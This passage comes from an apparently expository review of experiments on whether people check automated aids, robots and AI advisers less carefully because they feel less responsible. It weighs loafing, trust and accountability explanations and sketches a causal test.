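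The rules of the experiment also gave participants a reason to check less, even if they felt no less responsible. Repeating a partner's check added nothing to the pair's result and took time away from the sums and the valves, for which each participant alone was responsible. In the collective effort model, this is a drop in instrumentality.

Cymek followed this up with two experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who had a partner and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team made fewer cross-checks and found 25 per cent fewer automation failures than people working alone. Those who had a partner but expected feedback afterwards on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person. Manzey and colleagues had also found that people loafed less when they expected individual feedback.

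When promised feedback, people with a partner went back to making duplicate checks, even though the feedback made those checks no more useful to the team. This counts against the view that they had only been avoiding redundant work. Their own performance had come to matter to them again. They may have felt responsible, but a wish not to look careless in the feedback would have had the same effect.

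### A second crew member

Skitka tested whether a second person would catch what an operator using an automated aid missed. Either result was plausible. People tend to perform familiar tasks better in company, but Harkins and Szymanski had found in 1989 that people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

The task again used the joystick, map and gauges and gave six chances to make each kind of error, but this time everyone had the aid. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the instruments and also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

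On average, operators made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. Adding a second person did not significantly change either figure.

Loafing could explain this, and so could a shared dependence on the aid. An average of 1.85 misses out of six means that an operator missed about 31 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two such people had watched independently, both would have missed an event only about 10 per cent of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. The pairs seem to have fallen well short of that. Either of the following would bring a pair back to 31 per cent:

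- **Loafing.** Each member watches less carefully than she would alone and misses 56 per cent of the events. If the misses are independent, both people miss the same event 31 per cent of the time (0.56 × 0.56).
- **Shared dependence.** Each member watches as carefully as she would alone and misses 31 per cent, but they miss the same events. Both have got used to looking at the gauges when the aid speaks up, so when it is silent neither of them looks.

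A pair may perform no better than one person because both people have the same habit, even if neither leaves the work to the other. To distinguish this from a case where people do leave the work to a partner, Skitka would have needed to record what each person looked at. Cymek and colleagues point out that the study did not directly measure individual monitoring.

A more mundane explanation is that the co-pilots were too busy with arithmetic to help much. They could not press a button themselves, so to prevent a commission error they had to look up from the sums, notice that a gauge contradicted the aid and say so before the pilot reacted, which even a conscientious co-pilot could fail to do.

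What did reduce errors was one kind of training:

| What the researchers told participants | Average commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's directives against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's directives | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people with such aids tend to make omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

The students who learned about the errors made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's directives made no difference, and none of the training affected omission errors. The last result is not very surprising, because a trained person can check a directive the aid gives but has no cue to check for an event it misses.

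Telling students that they *must* check made their duty more explicit, but only the explanation of how people go wrong clearly helped. It gave students a reason to doubt the aid or their own habits, so the improvement fits misplaced trust at least as well as diffused responsibility. It might also have made them feel responsible for catching the aid's errors. Skitka's comparison of the groups cannot show which of these effects caused the improvement.

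### Packing bags beside a robot

Onnasch and Panayotidis predicted that people would loaf more with a robot than with a human partner. To test this, they had participants fill gift bags with set numbers and colours of cotton balls in six-minute trials. Each participant had either a human or a robotic partner, and worked once with separate results and once with a shared collection box.

According to *Social Loafing with Robots*, neither the partner nor the shared box affected performance. But the participants who shared a box with the robot reported putting in the least effort, and they thought the robot performed worse than the human partner.

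That last detail makes trust an unlikely explanation, because people who ease off when their partner is good should have eased off more beside the human. But it is doubtful that the people working with the robot eased off at all, since they packed as many bags as anyone else and made no more mistakes. They may have reported less effort because working next to a clumsy robot made the task feel easy. The researchers suggested that their performance measures were too insensitive, or that the team setting had not made enough of an impression. *Lean back or lean in?* describes the difference in reported effort as only a trend.

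The result also seems at odds with Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that people claim more responsibility for an error when they imagine sharing it with an AI than with a colleague. If effort followed felt responsibility, people should try harder beside a machine than beside a person. The cotton-ball robot and the imagined loan system are very different partners, so the contrast is weak evidence. Still, no experiment has yet found that replacing a human colleague with a machine changes effort and felt responsibility in the same direction.

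### Inspecting boards after a robot

The circuit-board experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* measured effort much better. The researchers blurred the pictures of the boards, and participants used the mouse to move a small window of sharp focus over them. The researchers could then record how much of each board participants uncovered and how long they spent on it.

The 42 participants, all students, each inspected 320 pictures containing 96 defects, in four blocks of 80. Some worked after the robot and saw its red marks. The others worked alone while the robot went through a different set of boards nearby, so both groups had a robot present. The robot only simulated the inspection. Its marks were correct and complete for the first three blocks but left out five of the 24 defects in the last.

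Both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each picture and, with practice, sped up from about 19 seconds a picture to about 11. Both said they had tried hard and felt responsible, but the robot group found fewer of the five defects (3.3 against 4.2).

This result is only limited evidence against the diffusion proposal, even though performance fell while felt responsibility and visible checking did not. The study had only about 20 people in each group, a sample size chosen to detect large differences, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop in felt responsibility. Its statistical comparisons of search time and area also left out the final block, in which the robot made its mistakes.

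The evidence for the difference in detection is weak. The researchers report a test statistic of Z = −1.83 and a p value of .029. (The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the robot had no effect.) A Z of −1.83 corresponds to a p value of about .067 in a two-sided test, which allows for differences in either direction, and about .034 in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The reported p value therefore looks like the result of a one-sided test. That is defensible, since the researchers had predicted that the robot group would do worse, but the difference is not significant by the more usual two-sided standard.

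Even if the difference between the groups is real, it need not mean that anyone left the work to a teammate. By then, the robot group had spent about an hour searching for unmarked defects when there were none to find. The people working alone had seen defects in about a quarter of the pictures on their boards, so they had more practice at spotting them without help and more reason to expect one. The red marks could also have drawn the robot group's eyes away from the rest of the board. And after the robot had marked 240 boards without a mistake, people had probably come to trust it.

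The results could therefore reflect either loafing or trust in a good aid. A third group who worked after a human inspector with the same record and the same red marks would have helped. Neither the marks nor the lack of anything to find could then have explained a difference between the robot and human groups.

### Looking without noticing

The researchers' explanation is that people in the robot group kept up the routine of searching but took in less of what they saw. In a 2012 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, people likewise opened the information that would have exposed an aid's error, but missed the error and did not know what the information had been. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens found in 2007 that most of the pilots they studied scanned the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

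If the inspector on the factory floor behaves like this, she opens everything and spends the usual time on it but has in effect stopped checking. Her mouse movements and hours are therefore a poor measure of how much she checks, and researchers who counted only what people opened would wrongly conclude that the robot had done no harm.

Explaining the results of the board experiment by inattention risks being circular, because the only sign that people paid less attention is that they missed more defects, which is what the inattention is supposed to explain. An independent measure of attention would fix this, and the researchers suggest recording brain activity with EEG (electrodes on the scalp) to estimate how mentally engaged people are.

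Loafing is a loss of motivation, so even a clear drop in engagement would not be enough to show it. Attention can also fade in people who are trying as hard as they can, particularly at the end of 90 minutes of inspecting capacitors. People who worked alone inspected for just as long, but they had defects to find along the way, and finding one now and then may keep a searcher alert.

### Relying on a virtual assistant

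Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, claim more directly that people loaf when they work with a machine and hand responsibility over to it. They asked 102 people to imagine choosing company cars. Participants read test reports on five models and rated each car, with help from a chatbot that gave a verdict on each report. The verdicts actually came from a person who had rated the cars beforehand. Afterwards, participants answered questions about how they had worked and rated who was responsible for the outcome on a scale from "I was fully responsible" to "the VA [virtual assistant] was fully responsible".

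People who scored higher on loafing with the assistant assigned it more responsibility. The correlation was 0.71, which is very high for a questionnaire, and it seems to be the link between effort and responsibility that the diffusion proposal depends on.

Much of the correlation probably comes from the wording of the loafing scale. The scale included statements about skimming the reports, which do concern effort, but also "I adopted the evaluations of the VA" and a statement that the assistant had made the task quicker. As with Douer and Meyer's ratings, the correlation may show little more than that people who relied on the aid knew they had.

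Nobody did the task without the assistant, so the study did not measure how much effort people would have made alone. The correlation also does not show that participants on the whole ceded responsibility, because it reflects only differences between them and could be just as high if nearly all of them had kept most of the responsibility. Participants had little reason to be careful, since nothing depended on getting the cars right.

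One result suggests that the scale did not measure ordinary loafing. People who reported more loafing in human teams tended to be less conscientious (a correlation of −0.50), but loafing with the assistant had no significant relation to conscientiousness (−0.13). Stieglitz and colleagues suggest that this is because no teammate has to make up for the lost effort when the partner is a chatbot. They propose the term "smart loafing" for easing off to save mental energy and work more efficiently. A simpler description would be that people were using a tool, which is sensible if the assistant is good enough. If it isn't, the problem may be that they trusted it too much.

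The newer term "algorithmic loafing" involves the same confusion. In their conceptual review, *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues write that it may occur when people mindlessly follow a machine's recommendations because they are reluctant to engage with them analytically. Under this usage, an observer who sees someone follow bad advice cannot call it loafing without knowing why the person followed it, and most studies do not establish the reason.

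### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the largest experiment on effort beside an AI, and the only one with professionals doing something like their normal work. Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so there was a right answer for every candidate. The recruiters were randomly assigned to work without an AI or with recommendations from a perfect, high-performing or lower-performing one, and they knew which kind they had.

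Recruiters with the higher-quality AI judged the candidates less accurately than those with the lower-quality AI. They also spent less time on the résumés, made less effort, and were more likely to select the candidate the AI recommended.

Dell'Acqua had predicted this from a simple model. The AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* describes its precision. When *a* is 1 the score is worthless, and the larger *a* is, the more informative the score. If a proportion *p* of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score *s* is good is:

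P(good | s) = s^(a−1) p ÷ [s^(a−1) p + (1 − s)^(a−1) (1 − p)]

The recruiter can follow the AI, or she can make an effort that costs her *C* and always reveals the truth. If a correct decision is worth 1 to her, the effort is worthwhile only when the AI leaves her with a chance of error greater than *C*. Take a candidate with a score of 0.8 when half of all candidates are good, and suppose that *C* is 0.10:

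| | Chance that the candidate is good | Does she make the effort? | Chance that she decides correctly | Value to her, less any effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise AI (a = 2) | 80% | Yes | 100% | 0.90 |
| More precise AI (a = 3) | 94% | No | 94% | 0.94 |

With the better AI she makes more mistakes but is still better off, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses. Her employer sees only the mistakes, so behaviour that is reasonable for her can be overreliance from the firm's point of view. As AI quality rises, accuracy in the model follows a U shape. It is perfect when the AI is useless, because she then examines everybody, and perfect again when the AI never errs.

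The model predicts the result without a term for responsibility. A defender of the diffusion proposal could add one, because a recruiter who counts only part of a mistake as her own, like the inspector who discounted the loss, has less reason to make the effort. A more capable AI might also seem to take more of the responsibility. Diffusion and effort-saving would then both predict that people try less when the AI is better, so the experiment could not distinguish between them.

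The experiment does show that the quality of a machine affects how hard professionals work beside it, even when they have an incentive to be accurate. It is stronger evidence of this than the board inspection study because Dell'Acqua deliberately varied the quality of the AI.

The more experienced recruiters drove the effects. They were better at improving on the lower-quality AI's advice, but the same independence hurt them when the AI was perfect, because overruling a perfect AI means relying on it too little. Misplaced confidence in their own judgement, which is close to the opposite of loafing, may therefore explain some of the accuracy that recruiters lost when working with the best AI.

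### Recent studies of AI teammates

People may also do worse when working with a machine because they distrust it. Dell'Acqua cites his own earlier work to support the idea that mistrust can make people try less hard with an AI than with a human partner. This would fit a result in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), where teams with an AI member did worse than all-human teams. A human expert was secretly controlling the AI, so a bad algorithm is unlikely to explain the difference.

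The gap was not significant on easy tasks, and the researchers think performance suffered on hard ones because they demand more coordination. The gap may therefore have nothing to do with effort, since a team can try hard and still coordinate badly. A team score also does not show who, if anyone, eased off.

*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) studied group discussions with a generative AI agent and asked participants about loafing, using questions adapted from research on human groups. It compared three interface designs, called Roundtable, Peripheral and Breakout. Participants whose role gave them strong preferences about the outcome reported less loafing with Roundtable than with the other two. Among participants with more flexible preferences, reported loafing did not differ significantly.

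The effect is borderline at best. The researchers report a p value of .046 for the overall difference between the designs, but their test statistic (5.76, with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to about .056. If the effect holds up, changing the screen layout can alter how much people say they leave to an AI. But every design compared included the AI, so the ratings don't show whether people would have contributed more without it. They also don't show whether those who held back did so because the AI's contributions were good.

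## Tests of whether lower felt responsibility leads to less checking

The diffusion proposal depends on its last step, in which feeling less responsible leads people to check less. To test that step, researchers have to measure both felt responsibility and checking, and show that the drop in felt responsibility came first.

### Correlations among 39 students

Skitka's comparison of students with and without an aid provides some early evidence. Students with the aid missed far more of the six events that it failed to announce. Skitka's discussion gives their accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but they missed an average of 2.44, which implies an accuracy of 59 per cent. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), which describes the version published in 1999, gives an error rate of 41 per cent, which matches the 59 per cent figure.

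After the session, students who had used the aid answered the two questionnaire items about off-loading responsibility to it. Skitka combined the two answers and compared them with the errors each student had made. Here are the correlations for 39 of these students, along with those for three other beliefs about the aid:

| What students reported afterwards | Correlation with omission errors | Correlation with commission errors |
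|---|---|---|
| The aid let them off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| The aid helped them respond more accurately | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Estimated share of events the aid missed | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Estimated share of events on which it gave a wrong directive | −0.35 | −0.44 |

(NASA's digitised copy of the table has lost a row of numbers, so these pairings rely on the order of the rows and on Skitka's description of them.)

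The correlation of 0.66 between the off-loading score and commission errors is strong, and means that the score accounts for about 44 per cent of the variation in those errors. But students who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more errors, and that correlation, 0.59, is nearly as strong. With only 39 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.44 to 0.81, so the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance.

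The two beliefs probably went together, since a student who thinks an aid is accurate has a good reason to leave the gauges to it. Skitka does not report how closely they did, but an assumed figure shows why it matters. If off-loading (R) and belief in the aid's accuracy (B) correlated at 0.7, the correlation between off-loading and errors (E) among students who rated the aid's help equally would be:

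(r_RE − r_RB × r_BE) ÷ √[(1 − r_RB²)(1 − r_BE²)]

This gives 0.43 for commission errors and 0.21 for omission errors, but 0.21 is too small to distinguish from chance in a group of 39. Off-loading might therefore explain why students followed bad directives but not why they missed events.

Skitka's summary also contradicts the table. According to the summary, students who thought the aid most reliable were least likely to make errors, but the last two rows of the table show that students who thought the aid had failed more often made fewer errors. Skitka found the overall picture "somewhat contradictory". If the table is right, the contradiction disappears, because students who thought better of the aid made more errors, as the trust explanation predicts.

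Even that is not clear evidence for trust, because students who watched the gauges had more chances to catch the aid's failures and may have given higher estimates for that reason. The off-loading score has the same problem, because a student who stopped looking at the gauges because she was tired could truthfully say afterward that the aid had let her off-load responsibility for them.

People also give unreliable accounts of how they worked with an aid. In simulated flights described by Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

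Finally, Skitka recorded which buttons students pressed but not where they looked, so a commission error doesn't show that a student failed to check the gauge. The student may have read it correctly and followed the aid anyway. Students with and without the aid said they had tried equally hard, but they were asked about steering well and responding quickly, not about catching the aid's mistakes.

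### Telling people that they are responsible

A more direct approach is to try to change how responsible people feel and see whether they check more. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, did this with 93 people, most of them psychology students, who played human resources professionals. For each of two jobs in turn, they had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants. A dashboard rated the applicants, supposedly using AI. For each job, it overrated two who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise.

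Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the pages behind the ratings. Each applicant had an overview page that linked to detailed pages on education, abilities and personality, which in turn linked to a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot. The software recorded how long participants spent on each kind of page, how often they clicked and how many pages they visited.

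Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard, and one group received nothing more. The researchers warned a second group that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. They told the third that European data protection law (the GDPR) required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

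| | Basic description | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages visited, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds spent on transcripts, second job | 15.2 | 32.2 | 17.8 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The researchers also varied the format of the ratings by showing half the participants a single percentage for each applicant and the other half separate scores for education, abilities and personality. This made no significant difference to how much of the information behind the ratings participants looked at.

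Kupfer and colleagues concluded that the warning increased checking and that the statement about responsibility did not. The evidence for the warning is patchy, because the warned group scored significantly higher than the basic group on only four of the 18 measures of checking (nine for each job). Three of those four concerned the transcripts, where none of the dashboard's mistakes were visible. This may help explain why the warned group chose no better, even though participants who visited more of the detailed pages tended to choose better (correlations of 0.49 and 0.34).

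The evidence that the statement about responsibility had no effect is even weaker. For the first job, participants who read the statement visited an average of 2.15 more detailed pages than the basic group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more. The warning's effect, 6.86 more pages, is within that range, so the statement could have worked as well as the warning. A t-test on the published averages for the warned and responsible groups gives a p value of about .08, so it is also unclear whether those two groups differed.

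Kupfer and colleagues also left out four participants who had worked unusually fast on both jobs. Researchers often do this to remove people who didn't take the task seriously, but in a study of checking it may remove the people who relied most on the aid.

The experiment tests the proposal only if the statement increased people's sense of responsibility. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they had checked the dashboard's assessment because they "felt responsible for the selection decision due to the GDPR". The average was 3.50 in the group told about its responsibility and 2.64 in the basic group, which the researchers took as a sign that the statement had made people feel more responsible.

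But the question combines checking, feeling responsible and having a legal reason to feel that way. A participant in the basic group who felt fully responsible and checked everything should still have disagreed if she never thought of the GDPR, which her instructions had not mentioned. The higher ratings may therefore show only that people remembered what they had read.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments expect to be evaluated, so all the groups may have felt responsible from the start. This is plausible, and they could not have detected it with the question they used. If they are right, felt responsibility barely differed between the groups, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether it affects checking.

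They also cite research in which people performed better when held responsible for how they made a decision, but not for its outcome. That research fits this study less well, because the instructions required participants to verify the ratings and promised questions about their reasoning, both of which concern how they decided. The promised questions also added some accountability, so a clear increase in checking would have been hard to attribute to felt responsibility alone.

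In Skitka's training experiment, telling students that they must check made no clear difference either. Reminding people of their duty therefore seems a weak way to make them check. But the reminders may have failed because they didn't change how responsible people felt, and neither experiment rules this out.

### Responsibility as a link between the aid and the decision

Another approach is mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through something in between. Let T be 1 for people who share a task with a machine and 0 for people who don't, let R be how responsible they feel, and let C be how much they check. The analysis fits two equations (leaving out the constants):

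R = aT + error

C = cT + bR + error

The effect that passes through felt responsibility is a × b. If sharing the task with a machine lowers felt responsibility by one point (a = −1), and each additional point goes with three more pages opened (b = 3), sharing reduces checking by three pages through this route. The remaining effect, c, covers everything else, such as trust or tiredness.

Random assignment makes the estimate of a trustworthy, but not the estimate of b, because felt responsibility was not randomly assigned. Conscientious people may both feel more responsible and open more pages, in which case the analysis would find a positive b even if felt responsibility had no influence on how many pages they opened.

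*Unveiling the hidden layer*, an online experiment published in 2026 by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, measured responsibility as a possible link of this kind. The 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave their own answer, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Some also saw an explanation of how the car's features had influenced the recommendation. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI made clear mistakes.

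Matschak and colleagues studied when people abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Participants who found the AI more transparent did this less often. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with more switching to wrong answers. Explanations that make the AI seem more transparent could therefore help people directly while also encouraging them to rely on it too much.

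There was no comparable pattern for switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. This is what one would expect if responsibility affected checking, because people who check the AI's advice and people who simply accept it will both follow good advice, and will differ only when the advice is bad.

The experiment does not establish the direction of the effect. The researchers recorded decisions rather than checks, and asked about responsibility only after all 12 cars. By then, participants who had often followed the AI had good reason to hold it responsible, though they had received no feedback and so were not simply blaming it for mistakes they had learned about. The questions also concerned the AI's responsibility rather than the participants' own, and the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues suggests that one can change without much change in the other.

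*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* tests whether sharing a decision with an AI lowers felt responsibility. It randomly assigned 300 people to read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. As the AI's involvement increased, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 out of 7. The scenarios described how much authority the human had, so readers may partly have been repeating what they were told. Trust in the AI also rose, from 3.15 to 3.73, so if these readers had then checked the AI's work less, either lower responsibility or higher trust could have been the reason.

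### Telling doctors that they share responsibility

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu manipulated responsibility directly. In December 2025 and January 2026, they randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed the results of 96 of them, 24 in each group. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT after each diagnosis, and could change their diagnosis if the advice differed from it.

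| What the physicians read about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No particular division | 59% |
| The physician has full responsibility | 60% |
| Responsibility is shared equally | 50% |
| A reminder of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagree | 72% |

The groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the groups diverged only after seeing the AI's advice. As the diffusion proposal predicts, physicians who read that responsibility was equal agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those in the top two rows. But physicians who received reminders also did both more often, and they became more accurate. They seem to have been better at recognising which advice to follow.

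The result for equal responsibility is tentative. The equal-responsibility group did not differ significantly from the group with no particular division of responsibility (p = .07). It did differ from the group with full responsibility (p = .047), but this was one of six comparisons and would not be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Liu and Wu acknowledge that they did not measure felt responsibility. They also did not record what the physicians checked.

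The statements also divided responsibility between the physician and the AI's developers, who are people a patient can sue, rather than the AI itself. Physicians who read them may have worried less about liability without feeling that the AI had taken over any of their duty to the patient.

Telling people that they were responsible made no clear difference, as in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps the physicians already assumed they were responsible. If so, researchers will learn more by trying to lower felt responsibility than by trying to raise it.

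People sometimes describe checking less in their own work when they feel less responsible. *It makes you think* (2025) asked participants about written prompts that challenged an AI's suggestions and found that their reactions depended partly on how responsible they felt. One participant thought AI-generated choices that weren't the best might be good enough for a shortlist if a group of people made the final decision. But this participant was relying on other people to take responsibility, not on the machine.

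### Designing a causal test

The circuit-board task would suit a test that changes only how responsible people feel. Every participant would see the same robot's results on the same practice boards, then inspect the same set of boards after the robot had checked them, with the same red marks on the screen. Faults would have the same consequences for everyone. The researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that the inspector alone is responsible for each board, and the other half that the inspector and the robot share responsibility.

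Both groups would work anonymously, with no feedback or interview afterwards, so that neither would expect to justify its decisions. The wording would also have to avoid making the robot seem more likeable. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that when a chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more if it was warmer. Calling the robot a "teammate" might similarly increase trust in it as well as spread responsibility.

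Before inspecting the first real board, participants would rate how responsible they felt for any faulty boards that left the factory and estimate how many defects the robot misses. The responsibility question should not mention checking or the robot. Answering it might make people feel more responsible, so only half of each group should get it. The researchers could then see whether answering it increased checking.

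Researchers would need to measure checking in several ways. The software could record which parts of each board a participant uncovered and for how long, and an occasional question about what she had just seen would show whether she had taken it in. In *The Decision to Verify*, 87 per cent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some used the chatbot itself to verify instead of comparing several sources. Researchers therefore need to know whether people consulted something independent of the aid. They should also separately analyse the boards that came before the robot's first mistake, because anyone who catches a mistake will trust the robot less from then on.

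The results would mean different things depending on what else had changed:

| Felt responsibility in the shared group | Estimate of the robot's accuracy | Checking | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Same | Less | Supports the last step of the proposal |
| Lower | Same | Same | Counts against it |
| Lower | Higher | Less | Diffusion and trust could both explain it |
| Same | Same | Same | The instruction failed, so there was no test |

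A modest drop in felt responsibility should reduce checking only when a check is barely worthwhile, so researchers could charge participants for each check and vary the price to find where they stop checking. The loss from a missed fault should fall on somebody else, such as a charity, because participants who would lose their own money have a reason to check however responsible they feel.

In the earlier illustration, the check was worth 2 to an inspector who counted the whole loss and had an aid that caught 95 per cent of faults. If an inspector stops paying for the check once the price passes 1.20, she may be counting only 60 per cent of the loss. But she would stop at the same price if she counted all of it and believed that the aid caught 97 per cent of faults. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need her estimate of the robot's accuracy as well as her rating of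 her own responsibility.

The test would also need many participants. Suppose the instruction lowers felt responsibility by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of felt responsibility changes checking by 0.3 standard deviations. The instruction would then reduce checking by 0.15 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.3). Researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect, whereas Kupfer and colleagues had about 30.

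Another group could see the same red marks but be told that a human colleague made them. Nyilasy and colleagues' findings suggest that people might feel more responsible when a robot made the marks than when a colleague did. In one of their studies, the difference was 14 points out of 100 when the imagined error was serious. If feeling more responsible makes people check more, they should check more carefully when the marks come from the robot, as long as they think the robot and the colleague are equally accurate.

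A positive result from one instruction would leave some doubt, because its wording might have affected checking in a way the researchers didn't measure. For example, participants might have taken "shared responsibility" as permission to do less. The researchers could repeat the test with other ways of lowering felt responsibility, such as printing only the inspector's name on each board's label for one group and adding the robot's serial number for another. If checking fell most where felt responsibility fell most, regardless of the method, the wording of a single instruction would be an unlikely explanation.

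## Separating felt responsibility from accountability to others

A test of the diffusion proposal has to keep people from expecting to be questioned about their decisions, because that expectation can make them check more regardless of how responsible they feel. Some researchers have deliberately created this expectation by telling people working with an aid that they would have to justify what they did, and in several cases these people made fewer errors.

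Holding people accountable can reduce their errors even if they never felt less responsible, because it gives them a new reason to check. A drop in errors therefore doesn't show that they had been making those errors because the aid made them feel less responsible. Similarly, a tired inspector who works with a robot may find more cracks in boards after a cup of coffee, but that doesn't show she had been leaving the boards to the robot.

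### Two inspectors and one announcement

In the earlier example, one board in twenty had a fault, an inspector found 80 per cent of faults when she checked, a missed fault cost 1,000 and a check cost 1.50. Suppose her supervisor says he will trace every missed fault and ask her to explain it. Suppose also that she would pay 500 to avoid each conversation.

| Inspector | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
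|---|---|---|
| Counts the whole loss, and has an aid that catches 97% of faults | 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 1.20, so she doesn't check | 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.80 × 1,500 = 1.80, so she checks |
| Counts half the loss, and has an aid that catches 95% of faults | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 500 = 1, so she doesn't check | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 2, so she checks |

Only the inspector who counts half the loss has let responsibility diffuse, but the announcement makes both inspectors check, so the improvement alone doesn't show which kind of inspector improved. It also doesn't show that people were overrelying on the aid before, because each extra check by the inspector with the 97 per cent aid costs 1.50 and saves the firm only 1.20.

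Researchers also conflate the two ideas. Cummings wrote that accountability could erode if computers diminish a user's sense of moral agency and responsibility. That may happen, but a firm can keep demanding explanations from an inspector who no longer cares about the boards. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, separates the terms, treating responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a readiness to explain oneself. But these definitions leave out how responsible a person feels.

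Some definitions of accountability include its predicted effect. Wilkins quotes Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describing accountability as "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine it in more complicated ways. Under that definition, no experiment could find that accountable people attend to less information. It is safer to define accountability as an expectation and then test its effects.

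### Students who had to answer for their decisions

The same three researchers published the best-known experiment on accountability and automation in 2000. They told students working with an automated aid that they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors.

Both of these demands covered the aid's mistakes. Accountability for some other part of the job should not help and might do harm. In the joystick task that Skitka's group often used, a student who expected questions about her steering would have good reason to watch the target and ignore the gauges. People held accountable seem to direct their effort towards whatever they expect to be asked about. A general feeling of responsibility for the flight should make a student care about the gauges even if nobody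 will ask about them.

Two earlier conference papers by the same group instead describe their results in terms of perceived accountability. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported less automation bias among people who perceived themselves as accountable. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported that participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors, both in an experiment with students and in one with commercial pilots.

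The difference in wording matters because researchers can randomly assign people to justify their decisions, but they can't randomly assign people to *perceive* themselves as accountable. Those who do may differ from the others in many other ways.

### Pilots who felt accountable anyway

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in a glass cockpit, where computer displays replace most of the dials. The accountability demands imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference, but pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked more and made fewer errors.

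Pilots already answer to many people, which is one likely reason the accountability demands had so little effect. Their airline tests them, regulators can take away their licence, and a professional in a simulator probably assumes that somebody is evaluating the flight, so one more interview would not add much. Students who come to a laboratory for course credit have less at stake to begin with, so the same demand may be a much bigger change for them.

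Of the accountability experiments, this experiment provides the closest thing to evidence that an internal feeling makes people check. Pilots under more outside pressure did not detectably check more, as they should have if outside pressure were all that mattered. Checking was instead associated with something closer to felt responsibility, which pilots had taken upon themselves.

But the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and conscientiousness alone could produce the difference. Suppose 50 very conscientious pilots check 70 per cent of the automation's actions and 50 other pilots check 40 per cent. Suppose also that feeling accountable doesn't affect how much anyone checks, but that 40 of the conscientious pilots report the feeling and only 15 of the others do.

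| | Conscientious pilots | Other pilots | Average share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report feeling accountable | 40 | 15 | (40 × 70% + 15 × 40%) ÷ 55 = 62% |
| Do not report it | 10 | 35 | (10 × 70% + 35 × 40%) ÷ 45 = 47% |

The pilots who feel accountable check much more, even though the feeling has no effect on their checking. Experience could produce a similar correlation. In the real study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones, so if newer pilots also feel more accountable for how they use the automation, experience might explain the link between feeling accountable and making fewer errors. A pilot might also describe herself as accountable because she had just spent an hour double-checking the computer.

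Even if feeling responsible does cause pilots to check more, the study supports only the last step of the diffusion proposal, that people who feel less responsible check less. All these pilots flew with automation, so comparing them can't show that automation made any of them feel less responsible.

### When accountability makes people think

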